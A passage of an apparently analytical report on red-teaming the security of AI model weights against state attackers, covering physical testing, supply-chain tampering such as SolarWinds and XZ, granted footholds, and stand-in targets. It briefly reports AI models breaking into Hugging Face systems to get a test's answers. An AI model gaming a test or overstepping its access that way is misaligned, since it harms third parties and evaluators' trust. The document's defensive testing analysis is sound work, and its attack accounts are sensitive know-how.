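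Jamming is also illegal, even on the client's own premises. In 2014 Marriott paid $600,000 to settle a federal investigation into its blocking of guests' personal Wi-Fi hotspots in Nashville. Even pointing out a weakness can lead to criminal charges. Rasch recalled that prosecutors charged Stephan Puffer with hacking for showing reporters that a Texas county's Wi-Fi was unsecured. A jury acquitted him within hours.

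Armed guards are the most serious danger, because an authorization letter can't protect testers until somebody reads it. Testing guards without warning becomes more dangerous as a developer arms them more heavily. The sheriff of neighbouring Polk County told the Iowa senate that deputies answering an alarm would go in assuming a crime might be under way. In Adel, Leonard said the testers' backpacks had reminded him of pressure-cooker bombs, although DeMercurio and Wynn reply that no officer asked to look inside the backpacks before the arrest.

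Physical tests also affect people who are neither testers nor targets. Dimkov, van Cleeff and colleagues warn in *Two methodologies for physical penetration testing using social engineering* that badly handled deception can upset employees, violate their privacy and damage their trust in the organisation. A hidden camera films visitors as well as staff, and a night-time search of a shared building may expose another tenant's papers.

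A client can reduce most of these risks by making the test shorter, warning more people and holding it in daylight. Iowa's chief justice did much of this in October 2019, banning break-ins and after-hours entry by testers. The courts' new policy also required input from sheriffs and building security, according to Raccoon Valley Radio. Testers working under those rules can find out whether a receptionist challenges a stranger, but they can't learn whether anyone responds to an alarm at midnight. A short visit, like a short network test, also tends to miss occasional mistakes, such as a door that staff forget to lock one night in ten. *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) complains that laws written out of fear "create blind spots".

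### What states have done nearby

The GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, has sent teams abroad when hacking from Russia failed. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking* sets out the allegations against seven GRU officers. If deceptive emails did not produce a login, or the login did not give access to the right files, a team travelled to the target's location.

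In September 2016, two of the officers allegedly broke into the Wi-Fi of a hotel in Lausanne, Switzerland, and from there into the laptop of a Canadian anti-doping official staying at the hotel. Their colleagues used the stolen login to enter the official's network in Canada. Testers could have spent months trying to get into the Canadian headquarters without finding this route.

The same two officers and two others flew to the Netherlands on diplomatic passports in April 2018. Their target was the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which was examining evidence from the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal. They put equipment for attacking Wi-Fi in the boot of a rented car and parked it outside the hotel next door. Dutch military intelligence stopped them on 13 April with help from British colleagues, according to the Dutch Ministry of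 Defence's *Russian cyber operation disrupted*. DutchNews.nl (2018) reported that the group had not breached the OPCW's security.

The Dutch put all four Russians on a plane to Moscow. *The GRU close access operation against the OPCW in perspective* (2018) explains that countries usually expel foreign spies, partly in the hope that their own will be sent home if caught. The four therefore avoided jail, but the two testers in Iowa were jailed despite having written permission from the state's courts. The same analysis cites a Dutch newspaper report that the GRU was sending deceptive emails to the OPCW again a month later.

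The GRU officers did lose their cover and equipment, and one of their laptops held a record of Wi-Fi networks they had used on earlier missions. But a national intelligence service caught them, and a company can't count on one to watch for attackers outside its offices.

In another Russian operation, discovered in 2022, hackers connected to their target's Wi-Fi without travelling there. Volexity, the security firm that investigated, called it a "nearest neighbor" attack. SecurityWeek's *Russian Cyberspies Hacked Building Across Street From Target for Wi-Fi Attack* describes how the hackers guessed passwords at an organisation that worked on Ukraine, but couldn't use them over the internet because its online services also required a second proof of identity. The Wi-Fi required only a password, but the hackers were far out of range. They broke into another organisation across the street, found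 a computer there with Wi-Fi, and used it to connect.

The victim was in Washington, D.C., according to TechTarget's *Volexity details Russia's novel 'Nearest Neighbor Attack'* (2024). After the victim began cleaning up, the hackers lay low for a month, then returned through the guest Wi-Fi. That network was supposed to be isolated from the internal one, but one machine was connected to both. Volexity noted that the method removed the attackers' risk of being "physically identified or detained".

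A tester in the victim's own lobby with an employee's password could have discovered in an afternoon that the Wi-Fi accepted it. That test would have been legal and would have exposed the weakness that the whole operation depended on, without testers having to break into the organisation across the street, which they could not lawfully do without its consent.

### Signals that leak from equipment

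Some close-access spying doesn't require a connection to the network. An electronic device's radio emissions, sound and power use can vary with the data it is handling, so someone nearby with a sensitive receiver may be able to reconstruct some of that data. The problem is often called TEMPEST, after a US government codename.

According to a declassified history by the US National Security Agency, engineers at the telephone company Bell showed during the Second World War that secret text could be recovered from outside the building where it was encoded. They recorded signals from an army code room in New York from a building across the street, about 80 feet away, and recovered about three quarters of the text.

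Leakage would be a slow way to steal model weights directly. At an assumed rate of 1,000 bytes per second, one terabyte would take about 32 years. But an encryption key may be only 32 bytes long, and a thief who had already copied the encrypted weights might need nothing else to read them.

Ordinary testing firms rarely have the receivers or specialists to look for this. A company can lawfully measure its own equipment in a shielded room, so the obstacles are mostly expertise and cost. Testing whether people can get into the building does not replace that measurement.

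### What a physical test shows

Physical tests are good at finding faults in doors and in the way guards respond. In Iowa, two testers, De Mercurio and Wynn, needed only a few nights to find a courthouse unlocked after hours and to confirm that its alarm brought the police. Diaz noted that the officers who responded had trouble getting in with their own key cards. De Mercurio and Wynn say they got into every building on their list, often by trivial means.

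A test can also show how well guards check an authorization letter. The sergeant in Adel phoned a signatory. Such a call is a sound check only if the number comes from an independent source, because a burglar could print an accomplice's number on a forged letter. Leonard later testified to doubting that the official on the phone worked for the state. The video gives little support to the idea that this doubt led to the arrest, but the worry is reasonable. A company can address it by giving its guards a list of numbers in advance.

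A clean physical test adds less to a claim about states. The AI developer's hypothetical contract let testers try to get past entry controls, one of RAND's seven physical methods. Suppose it also let them try to reach the servers directly and plant portable devices. The plain count of methods covered would rise from 16 to 18 out of 38, and c from 0.42 to 0.47. With d still at 0.5, the board member's estimate after one clean result would be 12.7% instead of 12.3%. The wider contract would still leave out an employee's hotel room abroad, the neighbours' computers, leaked signals and a hidden device left in place for a year.

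## Intercepted hardware and compromised suppliers

A company may unknowingly buy and install a spy's hidden device, so the spy does not have to carry it past the guards. The coverage table for the AI developer's hypothetical test lists the services and equipment the company uses as untouched, and almost any testing contract would exclude them.

### How interdiction works

Interdiction means intercepting equipment on its way to the buyer to alter it. The clearest public description is an internal article by the US National Security Agency (NSA), *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), which Edward Snowden later leaked. It describes how the agency and its partners divert a shipment of servers or routers to a secret location. Staff carefully open the packages and install a beacon, a hidden implant that contacts the agency once the device is running. They then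 repack the device and send it on to the buyer.

The purpose was to "pre-position access points into hard target networks". In one case the devices were bound for Syria's state telecoms company, which planned to use them in the country's internet backbone. After several months, a beacon contacted the agency, which used it to explore the network and found that the same backbone carried a mobile phone system it had never managed to enter. The agency was soon collecting records of who called whom, and from where.

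The NSA's practice of intercepting shipped hardware became public in May 2014, and *Der Spiegel* published a fuller version of the document describing it the following January (Schneier, 2015, *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception*). Photographs showed NSA employees opening a box from Cisco, the network equipment maker, and Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama. Cisco noted in *Customer Recommendations* that the document gave no details of specific Cisco products and disclosed no new flaws. That offered buyers little reassurance, because an intercepted product can be tampered with even if it has no flaws.

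Cisco also began shipping some equipment to false addresses so that an interceptor would not know which customer a box was for. This is a sensible defence against tampering in transit, but it does not protect against tampering at the factory.

### Suppliers run by intelligence services

A state that controls the supplier does not need to intercept hardware in transit. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) used classified CIA and German histories to show that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had secretly controlled Crypto AG from 1970. They weakened the machines so that they could read customers' messages. The BND left in 1993, and the CIA carried on until 2018. The customers paid for the operation by buying the machines. *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?*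 (Nehring, 2020) puts Crypto's sales in 1975 alone at more than 51 million Swiss francs, then about $19 million.

The two agencies designed the flaws to pass customers' tests. A rigged algorithm had to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and, if anyone did find the weakness, easy to pass off as human error. In 1982, Argentina suspected that its machines had exposed its messages during the Falklands War. Crypto sent an adviser who blamed an outdated speech scrambler, and Argentina kept buying from the company.

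People who could study the design were better at finding its weaknesses. Two of Crypto's own engineers became convinced they could break one model by comparing 100 characters of encrypted text with the original message. Another engineer apparently fixed Syria's machines without permission, and Crypto fired him in 1977 after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian traffic. The Soviet Union and China suspected Crypto's ties to the West, so they never bought its machines, a precaution that a test of their networks would not have measured.

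A supplier's home country may not warn anyone. According to Swissinfo's *Swiss intelligence benefited from CIA-Crypto spying affair*, a parliamentary inquiry found that Swiss intelligence had known of the CIA's role since 1993.

Israel's foreign intelligence service, Mossad, similarly sold explosive devices to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, as two former agents described in CBS News' *Israel's spy agency, Mossad, spent years orchestrating Hezbollah walkie-talkie, pager plots*. Mossad built explosives into walkie-talkie batteries and sold Hezbollah more than 16,000 of the devices through shell companies. Some sat dormant for ten years. In 2022 it began work on explosive pagers, which it made under licence from Gold Apollo, a real Taiwanese brand. It hired a saleswoman whom Hezbollah already knew and who did not know she was working for Mossad. The pagers exploded on 17 September 2024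 and the walkie-talkies a day later. The attacks killed 39 people and wounded more than 3,400, according to *How Israel's bulky pager caught Hezbollah unaware* (2024), a Reuters investigation carried by Dawn.

When the booby-trapped pagers arrived in February 2024, Hezbollah put them through airport security scanners and found nothing suspicious, because neither the explosive nor the detonator contained metal. Anyone who looked up the unfamiliar battery would have found online shops and forum posts that the plotters had apparently invented. "You want to make sure that if they look, they find something," a former Israeli intelligence officer explained. The clean scan was almost no evidence of safety (its likelihood ratio was close to 1), because the scanner would have found nothing whether or not the pagers were bombs. The batteries drained faster than they should have, which was a better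 clue, but Hezbollah kept handing out pagers until hours before the attack.

An AI developer is harder to fool in this way because it buys its main chips openly from well-known manufacturers. No shell company could pass itself off as NVIDIA, but one could more plausibly sell the developer cables, power supplies or spare parts.

### Two tampered programs

Software suppliers give a state a cheaper way in, because one altered update can reach thousands of customers.

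| | SolarWinds | XZ Utils |
|---|---|---|
| First known step | September 2019: intruders are inside the company's network (perhaps since January) | October 2021: "Jia Tan" sends a first fix |
| Preparation | October 2019: an update carries a harmless trial change | 2022: other accounts press for a new maintainer; by early 2023 Jia Tan can change the code directly |
| Tampered version released | 26 March 2020 | 24 February 2024 |
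| Public discovery | 13 December 2020 | 29 March 2024 |
| First step to release | Almost 7 months | Almost 28 months |
| Release to discovery | Almost 9 months | 5 weeks |

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells a program called Orion that administrators use to monitor their networks. Intruders planted a program on the machine that assembled Orion from its source code, an attack the US government attributed to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. Each time the machine built a new version, the planted program swapped one source file for a copy with a back door, then put the original back. SolarWinds digitally signed the finished product, so customers' computers accepted it as genuine. Once installed, the back door waited about two weeks before making contact.

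As many as 18,000 customers installed a tampered version. The White House later said the intruders had gone on to exploit nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, or roughly one in 165 of those customers. The rest had a back door that the Russians apparently never used.

FireEye, a security company, discovered the operation after noticing that somebody had registered a second phone to an employee's account. The SVR had entered FireEye's network through a routine update. The company's investigators found that the intruders had stolen the tools its red team used to simulate attacks on clients.

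XZ Utils is a free compression program included in most versions of Linux. Lasse Collin, an unpaid volunteer, had maintained it for years. Someone calling themselves Jia Tan began sending useful fixes, while other accounts, probably part of the same scheme, complained that Collin was too slow. Collin, who had mentioned struggling with mental health, gradually handed authority to Jia Tan. Jia Tan then released a version that put a back door into the remote login service of some Linux systems.

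Part of the back door was disguised as test data. The script that activated it was in the packaged release but not in the public code repository, where a reviewer would normally look. Only someone with a particular secret key could use the back door. As with Irvine's imaginary saboteur, a tester trying the login service from outside would have seen nothing wrong.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the back door by luck. While measuring the speed of a database, Freund noticed that logins were taking half a second longer than usual and traced the delay to XZ. The back door had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but hardly any of the stable versions that companies run. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. The attack took more than two years of patient work, which suggests that a state was behind it, but that is still a guess.

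### Why a contract cannot reproduce these attacks

To imitate the SolarWinds attack, a client's testers would need permission to tamper with software that thousands of other organisations were about to install, and no supplier could responsibly give it.

In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tried something like the XZ attack without asking permission. They sent a few deliberately flawed changes to the volunteers who maintain the core of Linux, to see whether reviewers would notice. The maintainers were furious when they found out, and in April 2021 they banned contributions from the whole university. The researchers withdrew their paper. Their experiment tested only whether a reviewer would accept a bad change from a stranger, whereas the XZ attacker spent two years befriending a tired volunteer.

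Attackers also start this work too early for a testing contract to cover it. If the hypothetical twelve-week test had begun on the day of Jia Tan's first fix, the testers would have handed in their report about two years before the back door existed. A server that a company bought in 2024 may have left the factory already altered, and testers who arrive in 2026 can't simulate an attack on a delivery that has already happened.

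A company can pass a red-team test after a state has already entered its network. Any organisation that installed the tampered Orion update and then held a test in the summer of 2020 could have passed while the SVR's back door was running on its network. The testers would have had no reason to suspect a signed product from a respected supplier, and removing it would not have been their job.

Some alterations are also too deep in the machine for testers to detect. Testers examine a server mostly by querying its software, and the results pass through its firmware, the built-in code that starts the machine and controls its parts. Altered firmware can falsify those results, and an altered chip can send false data to the firmware. A laboratory might find the change by taking the chip apart, but red team contracts rarely cover laboratory work, and the client would need to know which chip to send.

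Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes that the NSA, the CIA and the US military's Cyber Command run test attacks on important AI systems every quarter, using state techniques "that commercial penetration testing cannot replicate". This would close part of the gap between simulated and real state attacks, but even these teams would presumably not corrupt a chipmaker's production line for an exercise.

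### Chips, servers and buildings

AI data centres contain many parts that a supplier could alter. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* lists accelerator cards (the specialised chips that run AI models), network cards, switches and all their firmware among the things an operator has to trust. It also warns about baseboard management controllers, small computers inside servers that let administrators control the machines remotely. These usually keep working when the main system is off, and an intruder who takes over the management systems can spread across a whole cluster. Few companies make the key AI hardware, so a developer that needs 100,000 of the best chips can hardly refuse to buy from a supplier it distrusts, as the Soviet Union did with Crypto AG.

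IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* adds that these data centres depend on some components made in China. That creates an opportunity for tampering, though it is not evidence that any has taken place.

The most famous allegation of hardware tampering remains disputed. In October 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese operatives had added tiny chips to server motherboards made for Supermicro, an American company, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. The story relied mostly on anonymous sources. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied it in detail, and Apple's chief executive called for a retraction. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre both said they had no reason to doubt the companies. An outside firm hired by Supermicro examined a sample of boards and found no malicious hardware.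 Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer version in 2021, which Supermicro also rejected.

Nobody has publicly produced one of the altered boards. If they had reached so many companies, somebody would probably have shown one by now, so their absence is strong evidence against Bloomberg's version of the story. It is much weaker evidence against hardware tampering in general, because a state that altered ten machines for one customer would leave far fewer boards to find. The NSA's own account shows that at least one agency has tampered with hardware.

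Builders can also tamper with the building itself. The United States let Soviet workers build its new embassy in Moscow, partly from concrete sections cast off-site. American inspectors found listening devices embedded in the structure, and work stopped in 1985. The building opened only in 2000, after Americans had replaced its top floors. A company that builds a data centre quickly, with hundreds of subcontracted electricians and plumbers, faces a similar problem, and a red team that arrives after the walls are closed can do little about it.

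### Work that must start years ahead

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) sets out what protection against top-priority state operations might require. The draft, version 0.1, concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, so that AI developers can reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to.

Chip security takes the most advance planning. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that have a built-in identity, run only signed code, encrypt what they send to each other and keep the host server from reading their memory. Manufacturers have to include these features before they send a design to the factory, so a developer that waits until the chips are on sale is too late to request them. Current products don't fully provide this protection. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation depends on the server's main processor, and commercial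 suppliers exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist. Even if a red team found a weakness like this in a week, the developer might wait years for a chip that fixes it.

Under the draft, developers would also keep an inventory of their suppliers, assess them continuously, screen outside staff who work on critical parts and pass the same duties down to subcontractors. Chipmakers would guard against tampering throughout design and manufacture, because an attacker at the factory could "install hardware backdoors that bypass all other security mechanisms". A US government programme for trusted chip factories could help with some components, but private companies can use it only when working for the government.

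On delivery, the developer would check that a sample of accelerators worked as specified. It would also inspect critical hardware with methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. Sampling is unlikely to catch a state that alters only a few accelerators. Suppose a developer buys 100,000 accelerators, a state has altered 20 of them, and the developer inspects 500 at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one altered accelerator is 1 − 0.995^20, or about 10%. If inspectors recognise an altered accelerator only half the time, the chance of catching one falls to 5%. To have a 95% chance of including one in the sample, the developer would have to inspect almost 14,000. If the state had altered the design, every accelerator would carry the change, and inspecting one would be enough, provided the inspectors could recognise the change.

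The buildings would follow an American standard for rooms that hold secret intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling would form an unbroken enclosure with radio shielding, and there would be no windows unless safety rules required them. People would enter through pairs of interlocking doors, and two authorised people would have to be present at all times. Servers that handle the weights would sit in shielded racks. Much of this has to go in during construction, which is another reason to start early. The draft allows a company to certify its own building, but Thiergart and colleagues say they don't know how much assurance this gives compared with government certification.

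Other specialists have similar priorities. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that leaders from industry, government and civil society put a tamper-proof hardware module for weights among their ten most important projects and ranked specifications for top-tier red-teaming second for cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's contributors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming, and the paper discloses that the recommendations could expand the company's market.

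The most useful measure against an altered part may be one that assumes the part is already installed. The draft would place the weights in an isolated network and, as RAND also recommends, cap how fast data can leave it, so that even an altered part could send the weights out only very slowly. Testers can check the cap by trying to exceed it from inside the network. But the device that enforces the cap also comes from a supplier. Thiergart and colleagues require links between sites to use two encryption devices in a row from different manufacturers, so that one corrupt supplier can't defeat the encryption alone. They don't require a second manufacturer for the device that enforces the cap.

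## Granting testers abilities they do not have

Testers can also start by assuming that part of an attack has already succeeded. Ten contractors cannot corrupt a chipmaker or spend a million dollars on a secret flaw, but the test's organizers can give them what such an operation would have gained and let them continue from there. This is the main way to make up for testers' limited skill, time and access.

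Even military testers lack some of what advanced attackers have. *Cyber Assessment Program*, a report from DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, compared American military red teams in fiscal year 2021 with the advanced attackers described by intelligence agencies. The most common gaps included too little time on the network, limited tools and unrealistic rules of engagement.

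### White cards and leg-ups

In military exercises, a white card is a ruling by the controllers that something has happened, although nobody has done it. Jennifer McArdle, a defence researcher quoted by AFPC, an American think tank, described the practice as "the literal use of a note card". *Cyber Exercise Playbook* (Kick, 2014) explains that planners write a list of such events, and a control group introduces them as the exercise runs. Some exercises consist entirely of scripted events discussed around a table, while others mix them with live attacks.

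Some cards only describe the result of an attack. The U.S. Army's *Integrating Cyber Protection Teams Into Training Exercises* describes the usual practice of handing the people in training a card that lists what a cyberattack is doing, with no effect on the network. This can test how people make decisions, but it can't test whether a firewall would have stopped the attacker's next step. A card can produce evidence about the defences only if it gives the testers something that works, such as a login, and everything they do with it is real.

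The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) defines a "leg-up" in European bank tests as assistance or information that lets testers continue when they cannot advance on their own and have "no other reasonable alternative". Under the guidance, any information given in advance should be something an advanced attacker could have obtained with more time and no legal or ethical limits. The client should not hand over the flags themselves or switch off security controls.

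Some commercial tests give the testers access to the inside of the network from the start. Testers often call this an "assumed breach", according to *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025), and the test can be loud or quiet. A loud test can show whether the controls block an intruder, but only a quiet one shows whether the defenders would notice an intruder who was trying to hide.

### How to make a grant

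The controllers start by choosing an ability that the state plausibly has and the testers lack. The untouched column of a coverage table is a good place to look.

The controllers then decide what the ability would let an attacker do. A secret flaw in a firewall gives an attacker control of the firewall, but not of every machine behind it. An altered chip on an isolated network might run the attacker's code but have no way to send anything out. The controllers should write down their decision before the test, because afterwards both the testers and the defenders will have a stake in it.

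Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025), the client's control team and a test manager from the supervising authority must agree to each leg-up. The test plan states what the leg-up consists of, who will provide it and by when. Leg-ups need preparation because a convincing account or device can take weeks to set up.

The controllers also need a rule for when to grant an ability. *Leg-ups in TIBER testing*, a guide by the testing firm mnemonic, gives examples in which testers might have to spend two weeks attacking from outside before they receive a foothold, or a week looking for a system before anyone tells them where it is. Those attempts give the defenders a fair chance to catch the testers. Once the condition is met, mnemonic prefers to ask first for information, then for help with a task, and for direct access only if neither is enough.

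Every grant goes into a log. For each one, mnemonic records a code, the reason, what it compensates for, the condition that triggers it and whether the controllers have approved it. A company that wants to use the result as evidence should also record the exact time, the machine and everyone who knew. The testers then continue from their new position without further help, unless the controllers log that help too.

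### Four grants

To imitate a state that has a zero-day in the device that lets employees connect from home, the controllers can install a harmless remote-control program on the device and give the testers the key. In a similar case, mnemonic's testers were imitating a group that usually breaks in through web servers. They spent weeks on a few internet-facing servers without finding a usable flaw, and a hint about file locations didn't help. The client then installed a web shell, a hidden program that lets someone send commands to a web server, and the testers used it to complete the scenario.

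Testers who are given control of a device in this way can learn what it can reach, whether anyone notices it behaving oddly, and whether the passwords that pass through it give access to anything important. They assume that the flaw exists, that the state has it, and that using it would not crash the device or set off an alarm.

An administrator's credentials are easier to provide, but the method determines how much the test has to assume. In another scenario of the test with the web shell, mnemonic's team controlled a Windows server that powerful administrators occasionally used. So that the testers didn't have to wait for one of them, the client asked an administrator with identical permissions to log in. The testers then stole the digital ticket that proved the administrator's identity and used it to move to other machines. This tested how far one administrator's access reached and whether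 the defenders would notice the theft. It assumed only that a suitable administrator would have logged in eventually. Handing over a password, which mnemonic treats as a last resort, would have meant assuming the theft as well.

If testers are given a cooperative insider, the controllers have to choose whose access to grant. A researcher who runs experiments on the model would expose different weaknesses from an administrator who maintains the approval software. The test then measures how well the company contains that person, but not how hard they would be to recruit. The result also depends on a volunteer behaving like a real recruit, which is doubtful. A volunteer who doesn't risk prison may be calmer than a real traitor, but also lacks the months of coaching that a professional handler could give.

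A pre-installed implant represents an intercepted server or a tampered update. The controllers put a harmless program on a server before it joins the network and later tell the testers how to reach it. This grant is well suited to testing the defences in the draft SL5 standard that should keep working after the outer ones have failed, such as the cap on outgoing data and the accelerators' protection against a compromised server. Testers with full control of that server can try to defeat both. For example, they can try a series of operations that are each permitted but together leak data, which Thiergart and colleagues say current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent.

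In the implant test, testers assume that the tampering would have survived the factory, the delivery and any inspection. The test is also a poor measure of detection, because the ordinary program they use is easier to find than altered firmware. Defenders who find the program might still miss a real implant.

### What a clean result then supports

If testers are given an ability they lack and still cannot get past a layer of defense, the result supports the claim that this layer held even though another had failed. That claim is narrower than "the company is secure", but the evidence for it is stronger.

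In an invented example, an AI developer has an outer layer of security that keeps strangers off its internal network and an inner layer that should stop anyone on that network from copying the weights. A board member assumes that a particular state could get past the outer layer, and thinks there is a 30% chance that the inner layer would stop it. Even if the inner layer would stop a direct attack, the state might go around it, perhaps by recruiting the people who run it. The board member thinks there is only a one-in-three chance that the state would fail to find a way around. By these estimates, the company has a 10% chance (30% × 1/3) of resisting the state.

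Suppose testers who start outside have a 40% chance of getting past the outer layer before the contract ends. As in the earlier examples, an inner layer that would stop the state is certain to stop the testers, but if it is too weak to stop the state, testers who reach it have a 60% chance of getting through. Testers who start outside would therefore expose a weak inner layer 24% of the time, so a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.76, or about 1.3. If the controllers grant a foothold inside the outer layer on the first day, the testers would expose it 60% of the time, and the ratio rises to 1 / 0.4, or 2.5.

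| Claim | Before the test | Clean result, no grant | Clean result after a granted foothold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inner layer would stop this state | 30% | 36% | 52% |
| The company would resist this state | 10% | 12% | 17% |

The grant adds much more to the narrow claim than to the broad one. The bottom row could never exceed 33%, however many clean results the company collected with this grant, because none of the tests would cover the ways around the inner layer. But the example probably understates the grant's benefit, since testers who skip the outer layer can spend the whole contract on the inner one.

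A successful attack proves less when testers are given a foothold than when they start outside and demonstrate a complete route to the weights. It demonstrates a route only for attackers who can get that foothold, and the company needs other evidence about who can. Making the testers try from outside first, as mnemonic does, preserves some evidence about the outer layer.

### How grants go wrong

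The defenders may learn about the grant. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) warns that telling them compromises the test's integrity, and that the bank may then not receive its attestation, the official confirmation of the test. Smaller clues can also reveal a test, so mnemonic advises clients not to name an account "Test Account", and to ship equipment to a neutral address without mentioning the testing firm. In the example, if a leak alerted the defenders and halved the testers' chance of getting through a weak inner layer to 30%, the likelihood ratio would fall from 2.5 to 1.4, barely better than in the test without a grant.

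A grant can also provide less than the real ability would. An administrator's password is of little use without the second proof of identity, which a thief in control of the administrator's laptop might also have. A foothold on a closely monitored server is a poor substitute for one on a network appliance that can't run monitoring software. mnemonic's rule of giving the smallest useful help makes sense when the aim is to keep a test moving, but a test meant to support a claim about security against states should grant whatever the state would have, even if that is a lot. For example, the controllers should decide beforehand whether testers who lose their foothold get another, since a state with several zero-days would use the next one.

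Controllers may also have reasons to grant testers few abilities. In Millennium Challenge 2002, an American war game, the controllers' rulings favoured the side playing the United States over the team playing its enemy.

Time is especially hard to grant. Starting testers with a foothold saves them only the weeks they would have spent getting in, so giving them more time requires a longer test. In fiscal year 2021, DOT&E paid for long-running operations at six major US military commands to give red teams more time than one- or two-week exercises allow. But a shortage of planners and operators made these operations "more 'part-time' than persistent".

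Testers may never get to combine the abilities they are granted. mnemonic keeps these leg-ups separate for each attack scenario, so testers can't use one scenario's leg-up directly in another. This keeps the results easy to interpret, but a state could use a zero-day and an insider together. For example, an attacker with a stolen login might be able to request a copy of the weights, and an insider might be able to approve the request. The company would pass both tests because each attack would fail alone, but the two together could take the weights.

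Four grants can form 11 combinations of two or more, too many to test separately. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, suggest a more efficient order for exercises in which testers try to sabotage an AI model or plant hidden behaviour in it. The first rounds give the testers full access to the system, knowledge of its defences and plenty of time. Later rounds take these advantages away to find the minimum defences that would detect and block an attack. The same order would work for theft. If testers with all four grants fail, the same team would have little reason to try again with fewer. If they succeed, the company can remove one grant at a time to learn which ones they needed.

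As mnemonic points out, a password that the client hands over doesn't leave the traces that a stolen ticket would. If the testers then go unnoticed, the client can't tell whether its monitoring would have caught the theft. Defenders may also ignore the testers' program because an administrator installed it through the normal approval process. Either problem weakens any conclusion about detection, though it doesn't necessarily invalidate a finding that the inner layer blocked the testers.

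### The complaint that the access was artificial

Managers may dismiss a bad result because the company let the testers in. mnemonic answers the charge of cheating by saying that the purpose of the test is to learn as much as possible. Exploring what happens after a break-in teaches the client more than spending the remaining weeks looking for a way in that the testers probably won't find. That is a good reason to give them access, but it doesn't answer a manager who doubts that the result applies to real attackers.

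Access given to testers stands in for abilities that a state has and the testers lack. States have used zero-days against edge devices, paid employees for data and tampered with software updates. A manager who calls the granted access unrealistic needs a reason to think that a state could not do the same to this company.

Suppose the manager thinks there is only a 20% chance that a state will take control of the remote-access device in the next two years. If the testers got from that device to the weights, a state that controlled it very probably could too. By the manager's own estimate, the company then faces a nearly 20% risk of having the weights stolen through this route alone, if the state tries it and nobody fixes the weakness.

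The complaint is fair when a grant gives the testers more than the real ability would. If the controllers had opened the server that held the weights, the testers' success would not show whether the defences around it work. The managers should review the list of grants before the test and write down how likely they think it is that a state could obtain each one. They can object to a grant then, before the result can influence their judgment.

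## Stand-in targets and capture-the-flag goals in tests of weight security

A red-team contract usually defines success as capturing a flag, an item agreed on in advance. An AI developer's obvious flag is its model weights, but it has good reasons not to let testers take them. The team therefore tries to steal a harmless stand-in, called a surrogate target. If the team fails, that is evidence about the security of the real weights only if the stand-in was about as easy to steal.

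### Why testers leave the real weights alone

RAND describes the weights as the "crown jewels" of an AI developer's work. If testers copied them, a complete model would sit on a contractor's machines, outside the developer's defences, and a state could steal it from there. The SolarWinds intruders did something similar when they stole FireEye's red-team tools. Deleting the copy afterwards would not remove the risk, because nobody can prove that it was the only one. A developer that rents its computers may also have no right to permit the theft. Microsoft, for example, bans taking weights from Azure.

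The developer loses little by this rule when the testers succeed, because a team that has opened the file and could clearly have sent it out has shown that the defenses can be beaten. The choice of stand-in matters more when the testers fail, because the board then wants to know whether the real weights would have been equally hard to take.

### Five stand-ins

The easiest stand-in to set up is a marker file, a few lines of unique text that the client stores beside the weights. If testers can quote the text, they have reached the place where the weights are stored. The text must not exist anywhere else, because attackers chasing a flag will look wherever they think it might be. For example, OpenAI models seeking a test's answers broke into real systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

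A full-size dummy is a file of random numbers as large as the real weights. Testers have to get all of it out, so it can test limits on outgoing data. But nobody uses the dummy in normal work, so any access to it looks odd, whereas many servers load the real weights and that traffic could help hide a thief. Anthropic's 2025 report on ASL-3, a stricter tier of protection, lists honeypots among the company's defences. Honeypots are decoys that no honest user has a reason to touch, and a dummy weights file works much like one even if the client never intended it to. Defenders who catch testers opening the dummy might therefore still miss a thief reading the real file.

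An old model's weights are real, and losing them would hurt the developer less than losing the newest model's, although a leak would still be permanent. But the old model may also be less well protected. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it keeps the weights of its more capable models under tighter security than the rest. Stealing a less protected model would not show that testers could steal the best one.

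Testers can attack a replica environment as aggressively as they like, because it is a copy of the developer's systems with nothing valuable inside. But replicas tend to be small and tidy. Anthropic's *Previous goals* describes a plan to simulate isolated networks "at very small scale". In October 2026 Anthropic said that it had built prototype environments, mostly to learn how much extreme security would slow its work, and had not focused on matching physical controls. That was reasonable for a study of productivity, but a red team that attacked such a prototype would learn little about the physical security of a working data centre.

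Testers can also prove that they reached the real weights without copying them. For example, they can calculate a fingerprint, a short number that depends on every byte of a file, and let the client compare it with its own. The client should ask for a fingerprint of the decrypted contents, since a thief who has an encrypted file but no key cannot run the model. This method tests the real defences around the real file, but it does not test whether a thief could get the file out.

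The table compares what each stand-in can test if the client sets it up well.

| Property of the real weights | Marker file | Full-size dummy | Old model | Replica | Proof of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | No | Yes | Partly, if it is smaller | Only with a full-size file | No |
| Location | One place | One place | Perhaps only an archive | No | Yes |
| Number of copies | No | No | Partly | No | Yes, if any copy counts |
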